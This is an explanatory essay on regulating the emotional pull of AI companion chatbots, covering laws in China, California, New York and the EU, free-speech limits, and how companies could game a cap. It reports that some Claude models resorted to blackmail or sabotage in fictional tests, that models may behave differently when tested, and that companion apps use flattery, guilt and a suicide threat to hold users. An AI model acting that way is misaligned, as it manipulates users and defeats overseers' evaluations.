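Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or virtual partners. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use other companion services. Providers must identify minors and move them to a special mode with reminders of reality and optional time limits. The Measures do not specify the number of hours for these limits. Parents must be able to block particular characters and see a summary of use.

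A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial internet regulator in any of several situations:

- It launches a service or adds a related feature.
- New technology changes the service significantly.
- The service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- The service may endanger national security or the public interest.

The assessment must cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service, but the listed topics include no measure of attachment. An ordinary update that made a model warmer might not require a new assessment unless officials asked for one.

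Fines are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. The power to suspend new registrations or shut down a service is a much greater threat. App stores must also check that a service has completed its assessment, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

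Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan told Legal Affairs Reference that the principles still have to become "executable and auditable technical code" (*Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy*, 2026). A standard test of emotional pull would be one way to do that.

### California: from reminders to time limits

California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so a general-purpose assistant may qualify whatever its maker calls it. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to AI and should take a break.

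An early draft would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use it more, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Legislators dropped both provisions, and the final law does not require operators to measure attachment. From July 2027, operators must report how many times they referred users to crisis services.

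In September 2026 California passed a much more demanding law for children, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's (2026) *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

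*SB 1119* (2026), reproduced by GovBuddy, sets the clearest numerical limits of any of these laws. From July 2027, a child may by default use a companion chatbot for at most one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these settings. An operator that does not determine users' ages must apply the child protections to everyone.

No trial shows whether two hours a day is safe for a teenager. The limit covers all conversation with the operator's companion chatbots, so if a general-purpose assistant counts as one, time spent using it for homework would count toward the two hours.

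Adam's Law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot talking with a child from claiming to be conscious or to feel emotion, expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering the child excessively. Many of these behaviours would also raise a relationship-seeking score. Existing graders could check for them, but the law sets no permitted rate.

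The law comes close to limiting how much the risk to children can rise between versions. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess that risk, describe its evaluations and cite any public benchmarks it consulted. If the assessment shows that the risk has increased, an independent auditor must examine the chatbot before release. But the operator chooses the tests and can avoid the pre-release audit by finding no increase, so it has a reason to find none. The law also doesn't make release conditional on a good audit result.

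Operators must assess psychological harm only if it is "severe", so a new version of an AI companion could make children considerably more attached without triggering an audit if the operator saw no severe harm in that. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032, which probably leaves out most specialised companion apps.

Operators otherwise need their first audit by January 2029, or before they first release a chatbot if that is later, and another every two years. They pay the auditor but may not tie the payment to the result. This is stricter than the arrangement for cannabis testing in many states, although the company still chooses its auditor. Penalties reach $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

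Adam's Law deletes the older three-hour reminder for minors, apparently from January 2027, when new California laws normally take effect. The safeguards that replace it don't begin until July, so California may require neither for six months.

### New York, other states and Congress

New York's first AI companion law has applied since November 2025. It requires a reminder every three hours that the companion is not human. It also requires safety measures for users in crisis, as described in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*.

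On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, including building emotional dependency, according to Levy (2026) of the Associated Press in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Companies must check ages by several methods, including at least one that does not rely on government identification, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

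New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for violations, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Levy adds that the penalties could include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. Companies facing these penalties will want to know what counts as building dependency. The New York State Senate's bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, has a section on rulemaking, so officials may be able to define this later, and a standard test could be part of the definition.

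Reminders have become the common requirement in these laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states that had companion laws by June 2026. Most require a reminder every three hours, either for everyone or for minors only, while Connecticut and Washington require one every hour for minors. Reminders are easy to verify, but none of the trials described so far tested whether they reduce attachment.

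Washington and Oregon have also begun to regulate chatbot behaviour that keeps minors talking. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* compares the two laws, both of which take effect in January 2027. Washington restricts excessive praise, imitation of romantic relationships, and attempts to discourage breaks. Oregon prohibits replies to minors that "simulate emotional dependence", but does not define the phrase. It could mean a chatbot claiming to need its user, rather than a user coming to need the chatbot. A grader could detect such claims fairly easily.

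The Future of Privacy Forum lists three proposals in Congress: the SAFE Bots, GUARD and CHAT Acts. In October 2026, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. The FTC, which once ran the cigarette tests, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The order did not set a limit.

### The European Union

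The EU's AI Act has no separate rules for companion models. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that do such harm by exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on that list, though a lawyer might argue that it counts as a social situation.

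A chatbot that used guilt to make a teenager stay up all night might break these rules, but a warm model that raised separation distress by 6 points, with no measurable effect on well-being, probably would not. Penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, far more than China's. Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious.

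Data protection law has had a more visible effect on companion apps. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, Replika's maker, €5 million for privacy violations, including the lack of effective age checks. The fine did not concern how attached people had become. The European Commission has also consulted on a Digital Fairness Act that would address addictive design in consumer products generally.

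### The free-speech objection in the United States

A chatbot's output consists of words, so limiting it raises a free-speech question that limiting ethanol does not. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to limit speech because of its content. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, so the government must show a compelling interest and use the narrowest effective means. A ceiling on a relationship-seeking score looks like a limit based on content because the score depends on what the model writes. For example, "I missed you" raises the score, but "Here are three options" does not.

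A model has no constitutional rights, so companies that challenge a limit on free-speech grounds argue that they express themselves through their training choices, or that users have a right to receive what the model writes. They can point to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as expressive. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned in a concurring opinion whether the same would hold if a platform left the selection to an AI.

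The best-known ruling on companion chatbots came from a federal trial court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son became intensely involved with one of its chatbots and died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

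Conway also allowed product liability claims over defects in the app's design, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. This helps the case for a limit only a little, because Conway left the constitutional question open and a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

If courts treat the output as speech, a state would need strong evidence of harm. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It dismissed the state's studies partly because they showed correlation, not causation. The randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence of causation, but it found no measurable damage to health, and a court might not accept attachment as a harm in itself.

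Regulating the product's design could avoid some of this. Rules on time limits, notifications, memory settings and a working exit apply regardless of what the chatbot writes. In 2025 a federal appeals court largely refused to block a California law restricting addictive social media feeds for minors, but it did block a requirement to hide "like" counts by default because that singled out particular content. By the same reasoning, California's two-hour default would be easier to defend than its ban on disproportionate praise, though the time limit still restricts how much a child can read and write.

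A human trial would probably not solve the First Amendment problem, even though the regulator would be judging a version by its effect on people rather than by its words. The Supreme Court held in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992) that listeners' reactions to speech are not a content-neutral basis for regulating it, and emotional pull is such a reaction. Requiring approval before release would add to the problem, because courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak. A regulator might do better to let companies release a version and act afterwards on evidence of harm.

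In *Rubin v. Coors Brewing* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on printing alcohol content on beer labels, which Congress had passed to stop brewers from competing on strength. The Court suggested limiting the alcohol directly as one alternative that would intrude less on speech. A companion model's strength lies mostly in what it writes, so for these models the distinction between limiting potency and restricting speech largely disappears.

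These arguments are likely to reach the courts soon. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that state chatbot laws may face First Amendment challenges. An executive order of December 2025 also directed the Justice Department to create a task force to bring such cases, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Laws that protect only minors have a better chance of surviving, because courts give states more room to protect children, although *Brown* shows that the room is limited. A rule requiring companies to publish a score would also be easier to defend than a ceiling, since courts usually allow the government to require factual, uncontroversial information about a product. Companies would probably argue that a score for emotional pull is neither factual nor uncontroversial.

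## How emotional pull differs from a drug concentration

Laws on alcohol, tobacco and cannabis each rely on measuring one substance, and more of it generally makes a stronger product. Companion models have no such substance, and the warmest model isn't the one people become most attached to. People also respond to the same model in different ways, the evidence of harm is weaker than for tobacco, and some users may benefit from the attachment itself.

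### No single active ingredient

A chemist can measure a cigarette's addictiveness fairly well from its nicotine alone. Nobody has found a comparable single ingredient in companion models, though warmth, claimed feelings, memory, voice and constant availability are all candidates. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, treats responsiveness, shared history and apparent personhood as separate contributors to attachment.

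Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied these features separately in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*. They had 115 people, mostly of student age, interact 18 times each with a Gemini model. For half of the participants, they varied the model's warmth and competence. For the rest, they varied two kinds of empathy: inferring what the user feels, and appearing to share the feeling. The table shows how much closer people felt to the model, on a seven-point scale, when the researchers raised each trait from its lowest level.

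| Trait | Lowest to medium | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +0.60 | +0.76 |
| Competence | +0.51 | +0.41 |
| Inferring feelings | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| Appearing to share feelings | no clear change | +0.27 |

People felt closer to a model that gave better answers, but only up to the medium level of competence, which most current models have probably passed. Below that level, emotional pull could grow as models improve, even under a strict cap on warmth.

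Changing one trait also affects how people perceive another. Raising the model's competence from lowest to medium made people rate it 1.1 points warmer, compared with 1.75 points for raising warmth itself. These ratings came from a single study session, so they are weak evidence about attachment over weeks.

Chatbots' claims to have feelings seem to create emotional pull partly by making people care about the chatbot. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) varied a chatbot's emotional expression, identity and non-verbal cues separately. Emotional expression affected how much empathy participants felt for the chatbot and how much emotional support they gave it. Cheong and colleagues point to research on users of the companion app Replika, some of whom felt obliged to look after their chatbot. People don't keep smoking out of a similar sense of obligation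 to cigarettes.

Memory appears to affect attachment less than is often assumed. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. The model received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a survey-based profile of the user for another, and no information about the user for the third. People felt closer to the model with each session, at about the same rate in all three groups. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues also found that memory made little difference to attachment. However, the number of personal details people shared rose fastest in the group whose model received summaries, so an effect on attachment might still appear over months.

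Constant availability may matter more than any of these. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that companions are available around the clock for little or no money, which makes them easier to reach than most friends or therapists. None of these experiments varied availability. Kirk et al. and Akbulut et al. both scheduled one session a day, so participants could not return to the model at will.

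### Measuring the effect instead

Some medicines pose a similar problem. NIBSC, the British institute that sets standards for biological medicines, explains in *Standardisation* that chemical methods alone usually cannot characterise products such as vaccines, and that a unit of mass cannot express their activity. Laboratories therefore use bioassays, which measure a product's effect on a biological system such as living cells or animals.

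The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines the potency of these medicines as their capacity "to effect a given result", as shown by laboratory tests or controlled clinical data. A further rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 21. Food and Drugs § 21.610.10 Potency* (2025), requires a test designed specifically for each product. With a similar definition for companion models, a regulator could treat a human trial as a potency test without first identifying what causes their emotional pull.

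Bioassay results vary between runs, so laboratories test each product alongside a reference standard, as NIBSC describes. If two millilitres of a new batch have the same effect as one millilitre of the standard, the batch is half as strong. WHO's *Providing International biological reference standards* explains that an expert committee approves these standards after collaborative studies and, where appropriate, assigns them a value in International Units. The tolerances are wide, and EDQM, the European body for the quality of medicines, gives 80–120% of the stated potency as an example of an acceptable range.

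The steered versions of Llama could serve as the standard for companion models, but meeting even a 20% tolerance would require a large trial. The warm and cold versions differ by 6 points in separation distress, and 20% of that gap is 1.2 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 28 points, a trial would need about 4,200 people per version to reduce the margin of error to 1.2 points.

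More funding wouldn't make companion models fit the arithmetic of a bioassay, which assumes that a weak batch behaves like a diluted strong one. That is reasonable for two batches of the same vaccine, but one companion model may attract people by remembering their lives and another by flattering them. The two could cause equal attachment in a month-long trial of adults but very different amounts among teenagers after a year. A regulator could therefore report how much attachment a version caused in a particular group, but should be wary of treating that result as the version's strength for everyone.

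### More warmth can mean less attachment

Larger doses of an addictive substance usually deepen dependence. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with their own trial, in which attachment peaked near a steering strength of λ = 0.5 and the most relationship-seeking model put people off.

A drug can put people off if the dose is too strong, and a model can put them off if it is too effusive. A new smoker who feels sick from too much nicotine can take fewer puffs, and a drinker can pour less whisky. Someone who finds a model too effusive can talk to it less, but each reply will be just as effusive unless the model changes its manner on request.

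The invented curve used earlier to illustrate the trial shows what this means for a ceiling:

attachment = 40 + 6λ − 3λ² − 4λ³

The slope of attachment with respect to λ is 6 − 6λ − 12λ², which is zero at λ = 0.5. Attachment there is 41.75, compared with 39 at λ = 1. The table shows the most attachment a model could still cause under different ceilings.

| Highest λ allowed | Most attachment still possible |
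|---|---|
| No ceiling | 41.75 |
| 0.8 | 41.75 |
| 0.5 | 41.75 |
| 0.3 | 41.4 |
| 0 | 40 |
| −0.5 | 36.75 |

A ceiling of 0.8 would ban only models that create less attachment than the strongest model it allows. A company that lowered its model from 1 to 0.8 to comply would raise attachment from 39 to about 40.8, and lowering the model to 0.5 would raise attachment further.

A ceiling of 0.3 would rule out the peak but barely reduce attachment, because the curve is nearly flat there. To bring attachment down to 39, the level the warmest model causes without any ceiling, the regulator would have to set the limit at about −0.16, which is colder than ordinary Llama. The real curve may be steeper or flatter than this one, but any smooth curve is nearly flat close to its peak, so a ceiling just below the peak will never reduce attachment much.

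Kadambi and colleagues found a milder pattern, in which closeness to the model mostly levelled off between the medium and highest settings instead of clearly falling. If that pattern is typical, a high ceiling would be useless rather than counterproductive.

A cap on the effect would avoid the problem. The regulator could bar any version that, in a randomised trial, raises separation distress by more than a set number of points above a fixed reference model. A model at the peak of distress would then fail, whatever its relationship-seeking score. A rule based on behaviour scores would have to ban the middle of the scale and allow both ends to get the same result, which would be hard to explain.

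A company could comply with an effect cap by making its model so gushing that most people disliked it. Average attachment would fall, but the model would probably flatter more, since sycophancy rose steadily with λ in Llama. The few people who enjoyed it might also become very attached, so the cap would have to cover the share of users with very high scores as well as the average. It would also face the free-speech objection to regulating words by their effect on listeners.

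### The same version affects people differently

People also vary in their response to drugs. Some smokers, known as chippers, never become dependent, daily cannabis users develop tolerance, and bodies break down nicotine at different speeds. But products generally rank in the same order of strength from one person to the next. A cigarette with 16 milligrams of nicotine per gram can give any smoker more nicotine than one with 0.4.

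With companion models, the order itself may change from person to person. Before their trials, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how warm and human they wanted an AI to be, and sorted them into "enthusiasts" (56%) and "sceptics" (44%). A level of warmth that appeals to an enthusiast might repel a sceptic. The main results held after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but this doesn't show whether both groups peak at the same λ. Culture may matter too. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that humanlike design had different effects on engagement and trust around the world.

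In the OpenAI and MIT trial, Fang and colleagues looked for traits that predicted who would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. People who had used companion apps before ended the month more dependent, as did those who trusted the chatbot more. People who tended to attach more strongly to others ended up lonelier, but Fang and colleagues do not report that they became more dependent.

Older participants in the trial were more likely to end up dependent, even though younger people seek AI companionship most. In the British sample, the odds of having sought it fell by about 2% with each year of age. The two findings can both be true, since seeking a companion is different from becoming dependent on one that researchers have assigned. The trial included only adults, with an average age of 40, so it does not suggest that teenagers are safe.

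Users often mention loneliness in their own accounts. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) separates people attached to a chatbot as a companion from those absorbed in fictional roleplay and those who cannot stop asking it questions. Loneliness was common in the companion group. Such accounts cannot show how many lonely people use chatbots without trouble.

Users also change an AI companion by talking to it, which smokers cannot do to the nicotine in their tobacco. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 17,000 shared conversations in which companions mirrored and amplified users' emotions. Fang and colleagues found milder mirroring in text chats, where ChatGPT disclosed about as much about itself as participants did about themselves. Two people who start with the same version on the same day may have noticeably different companions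 a week later.

Drug regulators deal with variation between people by deciding whom to protect. The proposed American nicotine limit comes from an estimate of the level too low to addict most young people, and toxicologists chose 5 milligrams of THC per portion with small children in mind. A regulator of companion models could similarly require trials to include enough lonely adults and existing companion users to report results for each group separately. This would work if the groups most at risk are known in advance. The current candidates come from exploratory analyses and personal accounts, so a standard based on them might protect the wrong people.

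### A weaker link to harm

Nicotine dependence is deadly mainly because it keeps people inhaling smoke. The case for limiting emotional pull likewise needs to identify a harm that attachment to an AI companion keeps people exposed to. Without one, a strong attachment would be more like a dependence on nicotine gum, and the FDA deliberately left less harmful nicotine products out of its proposed limit.

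One candidate is lost time with other people. In the year-long study of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, people who used the chatbot one standard deviation more intensely spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. But the accompanying loss of well-being was too small for most people to notice, and the link may not be causal.

Many people also give up companions easily. Of the 439 users who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that after the three-week trial comparing a companion with word games, 14 of 65 people went back to the chatbot and 40 of 65 to the games.

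Flattery is a more worrying candidate. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 participants. By the end of one three-week experiment, people who had used a sycophantic model were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Most participants who could choose between response styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood.

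Akbulut and colleagues found a similar result with models they hadn't set out to make flattering. After five days of advice from AI, people in two of the three groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice. The study had no group without a chatbot, so repeating the questionnaire could account for some of the change.

If flattery causes the harm, a regulator could limit it directly and leave affection alone. That rule would be better targeted, but engineers might struggle to comply with it, because flattery and affection rose together when Kirk and colleagues steered Llama.

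However, the main result of the longest trial to vary relationship-seeking was that four weeks with a warm model had no measurable effect on loneliness, depression or anxiety. This is reassuring about ordinary use over a month, but about little else. A trial that short could miss harms that take longer to develop, just as a six-week trial of cigarettes would find no lung cancer.

A trial of that size also cannot rule out rare, serious harm. Participants had a button for reporting harm, and they pressed it only for technical faults. About 800 of them used the warm versions. When an event happens to none of n people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, so up to one person in 270 could have come to serious harm in a month without the trial detecting it. Among 100 million users, that would be about 370,000 people.

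Severe cases have been reported outside the trials. Kirk and colleagues cite lawsuits over the deaths of young users as evidence that vulnerable people can come to harm. Singh and colleagues cite a study of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, which documented users losing their sense of what was real. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* reports that when the companion app Soulmate closed, most of the users in another study described the event as a death, and some tried to recreate their companions on other platforms.

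These reports don't show how common such cases are, or whether a less relationship-seeking model would have prevented them. A chatbot that responds badly to a suicidal teenager needs better crisis handling, whatever its emotional pull. Researchers followed smokers for decades and showed that more smoking led to more disease. No one has yet shown that more attachment to a companion leads to more crises, so a strict limit would be based on a plausible but unmeasured risk.

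### When attachment is part of the benefit

Some people use AI companions because they are lonely, and they may be looking for a bond. An earlier study by De Freitas and colleagues, cited in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, found that AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, mainly because users felt heard. If feeling heard also makes users attached, a cap on attachment would take away some of that relief.

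In a later, less encouraging experiment, researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-term students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another first-year student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did.

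Sam improved students' mood and expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students were less likely to respond to Sam with empathy. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they can care for someone else. The psychologist Nicholas Epley argues in Fortune (2026) that a chatbot creates no meaningful connection because it cannot give people the sense that another person knows them.

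The two experiments may be compatible, since a conversation with a companion could ease loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely two weeks later. The British trial is consistent with this, because the warm versions improved mood only temporarily. Those versions also increased attachment without making people less lonely, which is some evidence against the claim that attachment produces the benefit. If it did, the more attached group should have ended up better off.

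But most participants in these studies had other people to talk to. The 18 Americans interviewed by Vecchione and colleagues often didn't, or felt they had already asked too much of their friends. One, who worked remotely, called Claude a "pseudo friend". Another used a chatbot because they had no one else to talk to, and would not wish the situation on anybody. Most participants used chatbots to fill gaps in their other support, such as when a therapist was unavailable. Comparing a chatbot with a friendly stranger is of little use to people in this position if they have no stranger to talk to.

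Benefit and dependence can also occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but also reported more problematic use. A regulator would count these users as harmed, though many of them would presumably say the companion was helping.

Vermont exempts medical cannabis sales from its THC cap, and a limit on companion models could likewise exempt services that clinicians supervise. This exemption wouldn't help people who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't get a clinician.

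Singh and colleagues suggest a narrower test, for extreme cases in which a user withdraws from other people and comes to depend almost entirely on the chatbot. They argue that a model should not encourage this, whether or not AI companionship is generally good for people. A rule against encouraging such dependence could be adopted while researchers still debate milder attachment.

The most useful missing evidence on milder attachment is about people with very little company. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student experiment, thinks companions might be valuable for isolated older adults, unlike students surrounded by potential friends. A trial in that group could compare a warm companion, a cooler one, a weekly call from a volunteer and no intervention. If the warm companion left people less lonely after a year than the cooler one did, a cap on emotional pull would deny them that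 benefit, a drawback that nobody has yet had to weigh for nicotine.

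## How makers and users could get round a limit

A limit on emotional pull would give companies a reason to lower their models' scores, which they could often do without making users less attached. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tended to break down once governments relied on them to control the economy. Users could also get round a limit by asking for more warmth or switching to another companion.

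Suppose a company can take one point off its relationship-seeking score in either of two ways. Stopping the model from claiming to have feelings also lowers users' separation distress by four points, while adding a stock reminder that the model is software leaves distress unchanged. A company that earns more from attached users will do better with the reminder. Even a team that doesn't intend to cheat will tend to pick changes like the reminder if it tries twenty changes and keeps those that lower the score without losing customers. Cigarette makers' ventilated filters similarly lowered smoking-machine readings without a matching fall in what smokers inhaled.

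### Training on the test

Anthropic's researchers have seen something similar with a different problem, in which some Claude models resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas. Bad behaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the examples also included ethical reasoning. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce bad behaviour on separate audits, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect.

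A company that makes AI companions could likewise train its model to reply with reserve to the kind of lonely message used in a published test. This would lower the model's score, but it might remain just as effusive in rambling late-night conversations.

Training can also produce a real change. Kutasov and colleagues matched the 3% result with far less data by training on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing a dilemma, and the resulting model also did better on the audit. OpenAI reports that models it trained on broadly beneficial traits were harder to push towards harmful behaviour with adversarial prompts or further training.

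Secret prompts would help a regulator tell the two cases apart. If a model scores 4 on the published prompts and 6.5 on secret ones, while reference models score the same on both, the company has probably trained on the published set. But the prompts are hard to keep secret, because most companion models run on their makers' servers. A tester has to send the company every prompt, and the company can keep a copy. The regulator would have to replace the prompts after each round, or send them from accounts that look like ordinary customers'.

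Each new set would also need checking against the reference models. Outside researchers could not look for mistakes in a secret test, and a company that failed would learn little about what to fix. Regulators would need new tests from time to time anyway. OpenAI, for example, moved to simulated conversations partly because its older tests had become too easy to show differences between models.

Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so Anthropic has made the scenarios in its auditing tool more realistic.

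### Choosing the best result

A company can also run a test many times and report only the result it likes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies had done this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

A company can get a model past the limit by luck if it runs enough tests. Suppose the limit is 6.5, a model's true score is 6.7, and test results vary randomly around that score with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The model has a 16% chance of passing a single test. If the company tests 27 equally warm variants, the chance that at least one passes is 99% (1 − 0.84^27).

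The choice of grader can matter even more. In the study by Singh and colleagues, switching graders roughly doubled the average score. If companies could choose their grader, they would have the same reason to look for a favourable one as cannabis growers have when choosing a laboratory.

Independent testing would solve most of this, provided the regulator picked the tester and the grader. The company would also have to register a version before testing it and disclose every result. The drawbacks are fees, delay and the risk that an unreleased model leaks. If the grader stays the same, a company can also learn which phrases score well and tune its model to use them. The regulator could check for this by having people rate a sample of the replies, but that would add to the cost.

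### Moving the pull out of the replies

An app can attract people through features that a test of the model's replies doesn't cover. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Seewa AI, a companion site that Noé Campo built. Campo set up automatic emails to users who had not written for several days. One sample reads, "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

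*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that Character.AI emails users from characters they haven't met, to get them to try more characters. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports that after more than fifty exchanges, the app Nika AI produces a journal entry in which the companion describes its feelings about the conversation.

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five popular companion apps and found many more such features. Replika shows the companion as an animated figure in a room, with a diary that implies it was busy while the app was closed. Linky has daily tasks and slot-machine games. Whenever a user tries to close a chat, HiWaifu shows a pop-up suggesting similar characters.

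It isn't clear how much attachment these features cause. Memory and voice made little difference in the four-week trials, so they might not work if a company used them to replace warmth. The trials did not test notifications, avatars or games.

A company could also limit the emotional pull in the model's words to moments that the test doesn't cover. Farewells are one such moment, as the goodbye study by De Freitas and colleagues showed, and break-ups are another. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. A test that sends one message and scores one reply could not have produced that exchange.

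To catch all this, a regulator would have to test the whole product. Rauh and colleagues did this by hand. One researcher followed a script on a factory-reset phone, creating an account and a character, trying every free feature, then buying a subscription and trying the rest. The researcher also recorded any notifications that arrived during breaks of 4 and 25 hours. Two team members independently annotated the later rounds for each app.

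That is a lot of work for five apps. The team's initial list had more than 130, and an update could make the results obsolete. Even the 25-hour break would have been too short to catch an email like Campo's. Small developers could not pay for such a test. Seewa AI, for example, was earning only about $100 a month.

Checks on live use would cover every feature at once, including ones the regulator hadn't thought of. For example, a company could withhold notifications from a random tenth of new users and report how many in each group came back every day. This wouldn't require anyone to read private conversations, but it wouldn't distinguish attachment from other kinds of use. Detecting attachment means analysing what people write, which is a serious intrusion. Seewa AI told users that their chats were encrypted, but Campo could read all of them.

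### Users who ask for more warmth

Users can ask a model to act like a close friend. When Kirk and colleagues simulated requests to change manner, models that relied on written instructions to be warm or cold shifted by 3.9–4.5 points on the 10-point scale, while versions of Llama with a steering vector shifted by less than 0.25. Llama without the vector shifted about as much as the prompted models, so the stability came from the vector.

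The steered models were at extreme settings (λ = ±1.5), and a model in the middle of the scale may shift less. But even half that shift would take a model from 5 to about 7, above the 6.5 ceiling in the earlier worked example.

People already make such requests. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, found members sharing advice on how to recover a companion's familiar manner after an update. ChatGPT users don't always need to ask, because OpenAI (2026) lets them choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI presented these controls as part of its answer to people who missed GPT-4o.

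A regulator could therefore score each model at its warmest setting and again after a standard series of requests. To pass, companies might have to make a model's warmth much harder for users to change, perhaps by steering the model. That would also frustrate people who want a cooler model and novelists who need an affectionate character. The limit would be more intrusive too, because it would override what an adult had expressly asked for.

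Users might also compensate for a less warm model by talking to it for longer, as smokers make up for weaker cigarettes. The trial by Kirk and colleagues could not test this because it limited how long people talked. A time cap would prevent it within one service, but California's two-hour default for children applies to each operator separately, so a teenager using apps from three operators could have six hours.

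### Where users go when a companion changes

In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from chatting open-endedly. Fortune (2025) reported that in the preceding weeks it limited them to two hours a day, with further reductions to follow. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, teenagers pleaded for alternatives in Reddit threads, and small developers went there to recruit them. "You'd be stupid not to, right?" said Dennis Colley, who launched the rival HereHaven in January 2026. Minh Luong said the first 10,000 users of another rival, OpenCharacter, came from commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers.

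When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, many of the model's devoted users recommended Anthropic's Claude, according to PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* (2026). One user who wrote a guide to moving a companion found that Claude lacked a comparable voice mode, so they connected it to a separate voice generator and received the audio through the messaging app Telegram. A regulator could test Claude, the voice generator and Telegram separately without encountering that combination.

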